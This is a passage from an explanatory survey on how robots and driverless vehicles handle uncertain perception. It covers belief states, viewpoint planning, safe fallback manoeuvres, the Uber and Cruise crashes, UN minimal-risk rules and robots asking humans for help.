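The same problem affects trackers, the programs that follow each object from frame to frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames independently, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion, but a lasting cause such as glare could produce all 14.

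The length of the gaps between detections can matter more than how often the detector works. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a driverless car following another vehicle. More frequent detection prevented collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) proposes giving each tracked object a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether the detector can currently detect it. After a few misses, the tracker can then account for a possible detector failure instead of treating the car as gone.

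### Belief states and the tiger problem

Wald's test chooses between two fixed hypotheses. A robot also moves, and its surroundings change. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, handle all of this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that cannot see the true state of the world directly. The agent keeps a belief state, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in. After an action a and an observation o, it computes its new belief b′ in each state s′ from its old belief b:

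b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o)

T is the chance that the action leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in. O is the chance of making the observation in the new state. Dividing by Pr(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the beliefs add up to 1.

In one of their examples, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third is its goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities that it is in each square, from west to east, are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot can now be fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though all the squares it has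 seen look the same.

Their best-known example is about when to stop gathering information. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time.

| Reports so far | Chance that they are right | Expected value of opening the other door |
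|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| One | 85% | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 |
| Two that agree | 97% | +6.7 |
| Three that agree | 99.5% | +9.4 |

After one report, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but it should not open a door yet. After two matching reports, opening a door is worthwhile. Two conflicting reports cancel out and put the agent back at 50%. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run policy, which is to listen until one side leads by two reports. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five.

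This has the same form as Wald's test, except that the thresholds come from penalties instead of chosen error rates. They also depend on what else the agent could do with its time. In the original problem, opening a door starts a new round with the tiger placed at random, so extra listening delays the next reward. If the agent could play only once, it would do better to wait for a lead of three, which would give an average gain of about 5.2 after subtracting the penalties for listening, against 4.0 for a lead of two.

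Listening also leaves the tiger where it is, and the agent can wait in front of the doors indefinitely. Few real observations are so harmless. A POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information, since nearly every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward, crashes, and learns from the crash that it was in a dead end.

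### Moving to get a better view

When more pictures from the same place add nothing, a robot can move its sensor. Researchers call this active perception, after a 1988 paper of that name by the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) suggest in *Revisiting Active Perception* that weak computers and expensive hardware may have kept its methods from wider use.

One branch of it, next-best-view planning, chooses where the sensor should go next. *Look as You Leap* (2025) describes the aim as gaining the most information while avoiding obstacles and allowing for the cost of moving. *Erwin* (2026), about a robot that inspects apple trees for disease, sets out a typical loop:

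1. Update the map with the latest sensor data.
2. Propose a set of new camera positions.
3. Discard those the robot cannot reach.
4. Estimate the information gain and the motion cost of each remaining position.
5. Move to the position with the best score, then start again.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has stopped behind a parked van and is evenly split between "person" and "harmless", an entropy of 1 bit. It subtracts 0.1 from the score for every metre it has to travel (the numbers are invented):

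| Camera position | Reading is right | Expected fall in entropy | Travel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 60% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| One metre to the left | 90% | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Six metres, round the van | 99% | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

The short move is the best choice, even though the long one gives a clearer view. If engineers know how serious each mistake would be, they can score the positions by value of information instead of entropy.

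Velez and colleagues applied this kind of trade-off to a robot that maps the doors and signs in a building. The robot learns how its detector's errors are correlated between neighbouring positions, so it does not treat two nearly identical views as independent evidence. It then weighs the extra travel of a detour against the harm of putting a false door on the map. They report significantly better detection than with other methods, in simulation and on a real robot.

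A robot that chooses one view at a time can miss a better sequence of views, because a position that reveals little may lead to one that reveals a lot. *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception* (Yildiz and Raja, 2026) compares planners that choose single views with one that compares short sequences of views. For the most heavily hidden mug in the tests, the sequence planner revealed 63.8% of the target region and the others revealed 34.2%.

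Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine then Verify*, tested a planner that looks only for what the task requires. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist has to pick up a mug by the handle, or a knife or scissors by the part a person would hold, in a cluttered scene where that part is often out of sight. The system uses a generative model to guess the object's complete shape and keeps three hypotheses about where the handle is. It then scores up to 128 camera positions around the object:

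score = expected fall in entropy over the three hypotheses + share of the handle that should come into view − 0.3 × movement

The robot stops looking when it has confirmed more than 80% of the predicted handle with real measurements and one hypothesis clearly dominates. It also stops after five moves, whatever it has found.

The experiment used 100 simulated scenes for each of the three objects. A grasp counted as a success only if the robot lifted the object and held it by the right part.

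| Method | Correct grasps | Average number of camera moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.3% | 1.65 |
| Same system, no camera moves | 41.7% | 0 |
| Reconstruct the whole object first | 54.0% | 3.87 |
| Stop when a separate program reports finding the part | 40.0% | 0.39 |

Looking from new positions raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points. The method that reconstructed the whole object moved more than twice as often but did worse, partly because it used views on the side of the mug when it needed to see the handle. The method in the last row usually stopped too early.

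On a real arm, the full system grasped a mug correctly in 13 of 20 scenes, and a fixed-camera method did so in 4. For scissors, the figures were 12 and 3. Both methods picked up the objects about equally often, so the benefit came from finding the right part of the object to grasp. The full system needed only about 1.3 camera moves on average. However, there were few real trials, and they did not include the other methods that move the camera.

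In another experiment, closer to the delivery vehicle's problem, the first move brought most of the benefit. In *OA-NBV*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot choose one new position from which to see a partly hidden mannequin. After the move, its software detected a person in 90.0% of 30 indoor trials and 96.7% of 30 outdoor trials, compared with 43.3% and 16.7% for the better of two older methods of scoring positions. In simulation, further moves improved the view little or not at all. The set of positions the robot considered also mattered. When candidates were spread over a sphere around the target, seven of ten trials failed, five of them because the chosen position was inside an obstacle.

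Planning several moves ahead with a full belief state takes more computation. In *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization*, Park and Shin (2026) model sonar recognition of underwater debris as a POMDP with eight viewpoints, a movement penalty and an explicit stop action. Planning during the mission took 70 milliseconds per decision. A network trained in advance to choose viewpoints took 0.6 milliseconds and was more accurate, at 99.0% against 93.4%. They ran the tests on recorded sonar images, not on a moving vehicle.

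Deciding when to stop looking is harder when the task is open-ended. A robot told to collect all the mugs in a room may have found two on the table, but there could be another in a closed cupboard. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) write that it is still a challenge to know when the available information is enough. They propose a robot that would choose between finding a new viewpoint, handling an object, asking the user and carrying out the task, but they have not yet built or tested it.

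### How waiting failed in Tempe

The Uber test vehicle in Tempe had plenty of readings, but its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. The NTSB reconstructed what the software predicted after each change.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
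| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Without a history, the software relied on what objects with that label usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software never predicted that she would walk across the road, although she was doing so the whole time.

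A belief state that included her position and speed would have kept that information each time the label changed. The readings partly cancelled out as evidence of what she was, because they conflicted, but they could have combined as evidence that something was moving towards the car's lane, which was all the car needed to know to slow down.

Meanwhile the car kept travelling at about 20 metres a second. Uber had limited both the strength of automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a full stop takes about 42 metres, so the car would have had to begin braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

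The car travelled about 19 metres during the one second in which the software held back the brakes. It was already slowing slightly, but only for a right turn on its planned route.

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched that system off whenever the software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give priority to one set of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

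After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the one-second pause and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

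### When waiting is safe

Waiting is safe if the world changes slowly compared with the time the readings take. An adult walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a three-metre lane in about two seconds, so a "clear" reading from two seconds ago is weak evidence that the lane is clear now. A robot can gain some time for readings by slowing down. If the delivery vehicle starts braking gently as soon as it detects the object in its lane, it gets five seconds of readings instead of half a second, and stops five metres short of the object. If it identifies the object as a bag after two seconds, it can release the brakes and has lost very little time.

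Waiting also requires the robot's present state to be stable, meaning that nothing gets worse while it does nothing. A robot arm with an empty gripper or a vehicle parked at the kerb can usually wait for minutes. A drone with a low battery can't, and a vehicle stopped on a level crossing has to move somewhere safer before it does anything else.

Finally, the new readings have to add information, which they may do if the object is moving, the robot is getting closer, or a different sensor can take over. In traffic, waiting is sometimes enough because the lorry blocking the view drives away. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, states that most of its cars' requests for help resolve themselves. But fog rarely lifts in ten seconds, and a stationary camera soon stops gaining new evidence about a stationary object. A robot therefore needs a deadline as well as a confidence threshold. For a moving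 vehicle, the deadline is the last moment at which it can start braking and still stop safely, and it must brake then even if it is still uncertain.

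## Designing a safe fallback action

If the delivery vehicle's perception is still uncertain at the deadline for braking, the vehicle takes its fallback action. That action is safe only if the vehicle can complete it from its present position and speed, without relying on the perception that has become doubtful, and can then remain where it stops until its view clears or help arrives. Pulling in to the kerb fails the first condition if parked cars fill the kerb, and the second if the vehicle needs a blinded camera to find a gap. It fails the third if the only gap is in front of a fire station, where the vehicle cannot stay.

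Engineers have often assumed, without checking, that switching to a fallback such as a human driver would always be safe. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticise earlier systems based on this assumption. Their example is a delivery drone that lands when its camera becomes unreliable. Landing works over a field but creates a new danger over a busy road.

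### Inevitable collision states

A crash can become unavoidable well before the vehicle touches anything. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama (2004) introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for any state from which every possible manoeuvre eventually leads to a collision. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second, with parked cars on one side and oncoming traffic on the other, and needs at least 8.3 metres to stop. It can still stop if the object is 9 metres ahead, but at 8 metres it is already in an inevitable collision state, and a fallback that starts then can only soften the impact.

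To identify every state from which a collision is unavoidable, a planner would have to check every manoeuvre, without a time limit, against everything the objects around it might do. But one manoeuvre that avoids every collision is enough to prove a state safe, so the planner can check just a few, such as braking straight ahead and braking while steering left or right. It will reject some safe states because it didn't check the manoeuvre that would have worked, but it will never accept a dangerous one as long as its information about its surroundings is correct. If the camera misses a child, the planner may accept a state from which the vehicle will hit the child.

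### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha (2001) applied similar reasoning to control software in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which may perform very well but be too complicated to prove correct, with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can verify. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the machine stays within a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. A third program, also simple enough to verify, switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves that region.

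Sha illustrates the idea with sorting a list. A programmer who can verify only a slow sorting program can run a fast, unverified one first and pass its output to the slow one. The slow program finishes quickly if the items are already in order and corrects the order if they aren't. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose new flight controller had a backup based on the 747's long-established control laws.

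The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. If the delivery vehicle's simple controller brakes in a straight line at 6 metres per second squared, it needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed v, or 8.3 metres at 10 metres a second. If the switch checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre between checks, so the switch must act while the obstacle is still at least 9.3 metres away.

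Simplex protects a machine against bad decisions by the complex controller. It gives less protection against bad perception, because the switch also depends on estimates of where the machine and the obstacles are. If the switch relies on the same camera as the controller and that camera misses an obstacle, the vehicle will seem to be inside the recovery region until it hits the obstacle.

### Plans with a stopping manoeuvre attached

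Traffic complicates the calculation because the obstacles move. Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, in papers from 2018 and 2020, developed fail-safe trajectory planning for this situation. A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point along it. The vehicle accepts a new trajectory only if it comes with a verified manoeuvre that leads to a safe state, usually a stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a scheme of this kind, which works as follows:

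1. The vehicle starts in a safe state, with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre ready.
2. The planner proposes a new trajectory. The first part is what the vehicle intends to do until the next planning step, and the rest is a new fail-safe manoeuvre.
3. The planner works out every position that other road users could reach in that time, and checks that the vehicle would not be in any of them at the same moment.
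4. If the trajectory passes, the vehicle drives the intended part and the planner starts again. If it fails, the planner adjusts the intended part and repeats the check.
5. If no version passes, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it verified in the previous step.

Suppose a parked van hides part of the street, and a child could step out from behind it. The delivery vehicle plans every half second, and in its fail-safe manoeuvre it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the value used in the 2018 paper. At 10 metres a second, it travels 5 metres in half a second and then needs 12.5 metres to stop, a total of 17.5 metres. The plan is acceptable if there are 20 metres of clear road before the hidden area, because the vehicle can stop before reaching it.

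Half a second later, only 15 metres are left, and the same plan fails. The planner tries slowing gently to 9 metres a second, which takes 4.75 metres, and the vehicle would then need another 10.1 metres to stop. The total is just under 15 metres, so the adjusted plan passes. At the next step, slowing gently is no longer enough. Unless the camera can now see past the van, the vehicle carries out the stop it has already verified and halts just short of the hidden area.

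Choosing how hard the vehicle should plan to brake involves a trade-off. With a fail-safe manoeuvre that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need only 13.3 metres and could have kept its full speed with 15 metres left. But any stop would be more abrupt, which is worse for passengers and for the driver behind. Planning for gentler braking makes stops more comfortable but forces the vehicle to slow down or stop more often.

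*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) explains that such a vehicle always has a safe manoeuvre available because at every step it either verifies a new one or uses the previous one. The argument holds only if the vehicle starts in a safe state and the positions calculated for other road users include everywhere they could go. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the same check into a larger decision system, in which every behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal one.

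If the planner allowed for every physically possible movement, hardly any plan would count as safe on an ordinary street, because an oncoming car could always swerve across the centre line. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* therefore limits the calculation to movements that obey traffic rules. The guarantee then covers only collisions that the vehicle itself would cause, which is why another paper is titled *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019). If the rules allow people to cross only at crosswalks, the guarantee does not cover someone who crosses elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

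### Fallbacks that work without the camera

Fail-safe planning still relies on perception to locate the vehicle and everything around it. Sinha and colleagues designed a method for when that perception fails. It extends model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

Their method requires a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using only the sensors that still work. A flying drone that loses its camera can't avoid obstacles, but a drone that has landed in a field with its motors off does not need to. The method then has four parts:

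1. Engineers decide how large an error in perception the controller must tolerate. Anything larger counts as a failure.
2. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan may use only the sensors that do not depend on the camera, and it must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the wind does and whatever the error in perception, up to the limit.
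3. Both plans must begin with the same action. Taking that action therefore keeps the fallback available if perception fails at the next step.
4. If a run-time monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the last fallback plan and stays in the recovery set. Otherwise, it takes the shared first action and plans again.

In one simulation, a drone had to fly across a road without landing on it. With one controller, the drone slowed down as it approached so that it could still land on the near side, and crossed only when it had found a fallback plan that would take it to the far side. A second controller flew normally and looked for a fallback only after perception had failed, and the drone came down on the road. A fallback therefore has to influence what the robot does before anything goes wrong, even if this makes the trip slower.

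The drone had a perfect monitor, which no real robot has. Sinha and colleagues ran a more realistic test with an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a photo-realistic flight simulator. A neural network, trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. In a demonstration without a fallback, all 20 aircraft ran off the runway after it started raining. The fallback was to brake to a halt, which requires only a speed reading.

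They set the monitor's alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. They recorded practice runs in mixed weather and noted the monitor's score each time the network's error first exceeded the limit. The threshold is low enough that all but a chosen share δ of those scores would have triggered the alarm. If the recordings contain n failures, the chance of missing a new one is at most:

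δ + 1/(n + 1)

The second term allows for the small sample. Engineers need at least 20 recorded failures to keep the total chance below 5%, however large the neural network is.

After 100 practice runs, Sinha and colleagues tested the system on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have failed.

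The guarantee weakens if conditions in use differ from those in the practice runs, so the method suits changes that engineers expect, such as taking a system trained in sunshine to a rainy city, better than complete surprises. It also assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate. After an alarm, the method cannot return to normal operation. Each time mud splashed on a delivery vehicle's lens, someone would have to restart the vehicle, even if rain soon washed the mud off.

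### Avoiding states the model cannot predict

An engineer can calculate a braking distance, but there is no simple formula for when a tower of wooden blocks will fall. For tasks like this, researchers train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to check the robot's actions. For each state, the filter estimates how close the robot would come to failure even if it did everything possible to avoid failing. If a proposed action would lead to a state with enough margin, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the safest action available. This is the same approach as Simplex, except that the recovery region is learned.

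A safety filter that relies on a learned model can fail because the model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that must stay out of two zones. The training data included no trips into one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car enter the zone.

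Seo and colleagues therefore treat the model's uncertainty as a danger in itself. They measure epistemic uncertainty much as BALD does, using several networks that each predict the next latent state. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure, like a fallen tower. Because the filter evaluates future states, it can steer the robot away from failures while the model's predictions are still reliable enough to find a safe action.

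Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using recordings of familiar situations. In a test with the simulated car, their filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but only 43% when they raised the threshold by 0.3.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The simulation ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

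| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores the model's uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Avoids epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Avoids all uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter that avoids epistemic uncertainty halved the robot's failure rate and gave it the highest success rate. Avoiding noise as well prevented a few more failures, but the robot then ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts.

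Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse, and the tower fell less often with their filter than with one that ignored uncertainty. Still, a 20% failure rate in simulation is far too high for work near people, and they offer no formal guarantee for the filter as a whole. The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing new in the camera's view distracts the model.

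### Safe states for spacecraft, drones and robot arms

The right fallback depends on what state a machine can safely remain in. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it usually enters safe mode, in which it shuts down its instruments, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions. It can often stay in safe mode for days. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode ten days before it flew past Pluto in 2015, and engineers restored it in time. But if a probe entered safe mode during the engine burn that puts it into orbit, it would fly past the planet, so engineers usually program spacecraft to carry on through faults at such moments.

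A drone that loses its radio link can't switch off in mid-air, so it typically climbs to a preset height and flies back to where it took off, or lands. The return flight requires working satellite navigation and a height that clears nearby buildings. Operators also need to reserve airspace for the manoeuvre. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, requires normal flights to stay inside a flight volume and adds a contingency volume to it.

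A robot arm near people can stop almost at once, but stopping can itself injure someone. If the controller cuts the power, a heavy arm may sag or drop what it is holding. An arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand leaves the hand trapped. Engineers may therefore keep the motors powered while the arm brakes, and they need to give people a way to push a stopped arm aside.

### What the rules require of driverless vehicles

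The rules for driverless vehicles call the end point of a fallback the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, gives two definitions of the term. In January 2020, it meant a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised" when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. By June, it meant a stable, stopped condition that the driver or system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. Under the new definition, the vehicle must stop, but the risk only has to be reduced, not minimised. The latest UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead, which fits the weaker meaning better.

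The UN adopted these rules on 24 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

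Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the other agreement, which includes the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

Under these rules, a vehicle must be able to reach a mitigated risk condition when it can't safely continue, for example because it has a fault or is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, noted in comments on the draft that the vehicle must also avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. These duties can conflict, since a vehicle that stops in the middle of a lane has reached a stable state but may be blocking the road.

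The rules set out when a vehicle must reach the condition but not how it gets there or where it stops, according to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for official guidance from the UN commission that hosts the negotiations. Under the proposal, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples of acceptable end states include a parking space, the hard shoulder and even the lane the vehicle is already in.

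Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on automated driving for many years, thinks this definition is too lenient. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to count. He wrote the piece after Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco.

Smith's argument is based on the levels of automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. A level 3 system may rely on a human to take over when it can't cope, whereas a level 4 system must handle its own fallback. Smith would call a vehicle level 4 if it keeps driving safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition while it waits for remote advice. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it leaves the problem to others, and level 3 is arguably the better label. On this view, a company could not claim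 level 4 merely because its vehicles can stop.

The reporting rules may also make it hard for regulators to tell how often vehicles stop in unsafe places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April note on the draft regulation, points out that manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. The draft did not define an unsafe place either. Negotiators made further changes before the vote, and UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions new wording on fallbacks and data recording but nothing about unsafe stops. Consumer Reports wants US crash reports to state whether the vehicle had begun a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether it was using remote assistance.

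SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a vehicle that leaves its intended operating conditions must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on unresolved questions about the definition and about what a vehicle must do after it stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

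Smith makes a strong case for a minimum standard, but that standard can't ban stopping in a lane. A vehicle that has lost all its cameras on a motorway may be able to brake in a straight line but not to cross two lanes to the hard shoulder. Smith's comparison with a human driver is consistent with this, since a driver who suddenly couldn't see would also brake. The comparison would still count against a vehicle that stopped in a junction when it could have driven on to a side street.

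### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Moving out of the lane can be more dangerous than stopping in it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

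The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. If the software had classified the impact correctly, the taxi would have stayed where it was. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

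The side of the road was a good place to stop and the taxi could reach it, but the fallback failed because it relied on perception when the system had lost track of a person. Driving even a few metres is safe only if the way is clear, including under the vehicle, while standing still doesn't depend on knowing that. After an unexplained impact, a vehicle that has already stopped should therefore stay there until someone has checked, even in a live lane. Smith's comparison leads to the same conclusion, because a human driver who had just hit someone should not drive on. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how the software responds after a collision.

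### The freezing robot

In a dense crowd, a very cautious robot's planner may find that every way forward could lead to a collision, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

This happens partly because predictions become less certain over time. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres a second could be anywhere within 1.4 metres of their present position after one second, and within 4.2 metres after three. With a few people in a corridor, these areas soon cover the whole floor. But Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each person would not solve the problem. In a dense enough crowd, there is no free path if everyone else keeps to their course. People get through because they make room for one another, and a planner leaves this out if it treats them as moving obstacles that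 don't react to the robot.

Their solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. The method starts with a separate prediction for each of them, which gives a probability to every path they might take. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment:

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much space they keep from each other, and α is a number just below 1. If two paths meet, d is zero and the factor is close to zero, so the combination becomes very unlikely. If they stay 3h apart, the factor is about 0.99 and changes almost nothing. In the most probable combinations, therefore, everybody, including the robot, moves aside a little. The robot follows its own path in the best combination, then observes the crowd and repeats the calculation.

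The first tests used recorded crowds, which could not react to a robot. Trautman, Krause and two colleagues later drove a real robot through a busy university cafeteria 488 times and reported the results in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015). An extended version of the method did about as well as a human operator with a remote control, at densities up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Too much caution about other people's movements can therefore make a robot less safe as well as slower.

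Some people will not make room for a robot, perhaps because they are looking at a phone or are too young to understand, so a robot that relies on cooperation also needs a fallback that works without it. This is easy at walking pace. A robot that moves at 1 metre a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 centimetres, so it can move towards a gap that it predicts will open and stop if the gap does not appear. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop even with hard braking, so it has much less room to test whether others will give way. If nobody makes room for the robot, it has to wait until the crowd thins out or a person tells it what to do.

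## Deciding when to ask a human, and what to ask

A robot that asks for help too often becomes a burden, and one that asks unclearly may get the wrong help. A robot therefore has to choose when to ask, whom to ask and how to word the request.

### An office robot that asks where it is

CoBot is a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University that guides visitors to their meetings. It has no arms, so it always needs someone to open doors or hand it a cup of coffee. It also sometimes loses track of its position, because it estimates its position from the building's wifi signals. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) tested when CoBot should ask the visitor beside it to click on the robot's location on a map.

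CoBot keeps a set of possible positions. Rosenthal and her colleagues treated the robot as uncertain when these positions had a spread of more than two metres or called for different moves, such as turning and going straight on. They tried four rules for asking on an 818-metre tour of 12 meetings, all on one floor.

| CoBot asks when | Questions | Driving time (seconds) | Time waiting for answers (seconds) |
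|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,666 | 0 |
| The spread is wide | 25 | 1,523 | 200 |
| The moves conflict | 38 | 1,495 | 304 |
| Either sign appears | 62 | 1,511 | 496 |
| Both signs appear | 8 | 1,547 | 64 |

All four rules shortened the driving, mainly because CoBot overshot fewer rooms and junctions, but each answer took about eight seconds. Including stops to replan, the tour took 1,692 seconds without any questions and 2,015 when either sign was enough to prompt one. With the best rule, which required both signs, it took 1,653 seconds, only 39 fewer than without questions.

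It did so by leaving out questions whose answers would not change what the robot did. In a corridor, CoBot may be unsure of its position by several metres, but it should drive on from every possible position. CoBot asked 16 of its 25 questions in corridors under the rule that used only the spread, and none there under the rule that required both signs.

Five people who had never been in the building then followed CoBot to four meetings each. They rated the number of questions from −2 (too many) to 2 (too few), and gave −1, −1, −1, −2 and 0. Four said they would use the robot again, and the fifth would if it asked fewer questions. Five people are too few to set a limit on how many questions a robot should ask, but their ratings differed even though CoBot asked each person nearly the same number.

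In that study, the visitor was always at hand. Rosenthal and Veloso's later paper, *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, deals with a robot that needs help at a particular place, such as a lift or a kitchen, when nobody is there. The robot goes to an office and brings someone back. It chooses the office using a survey of how far people are willing to walk, when they mind being interrupted and how often they would help, and it tries to keep both the interruptions and the task time low. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, modelled how helpful each person is likely to be, which let a robot ask less often and still get more help.

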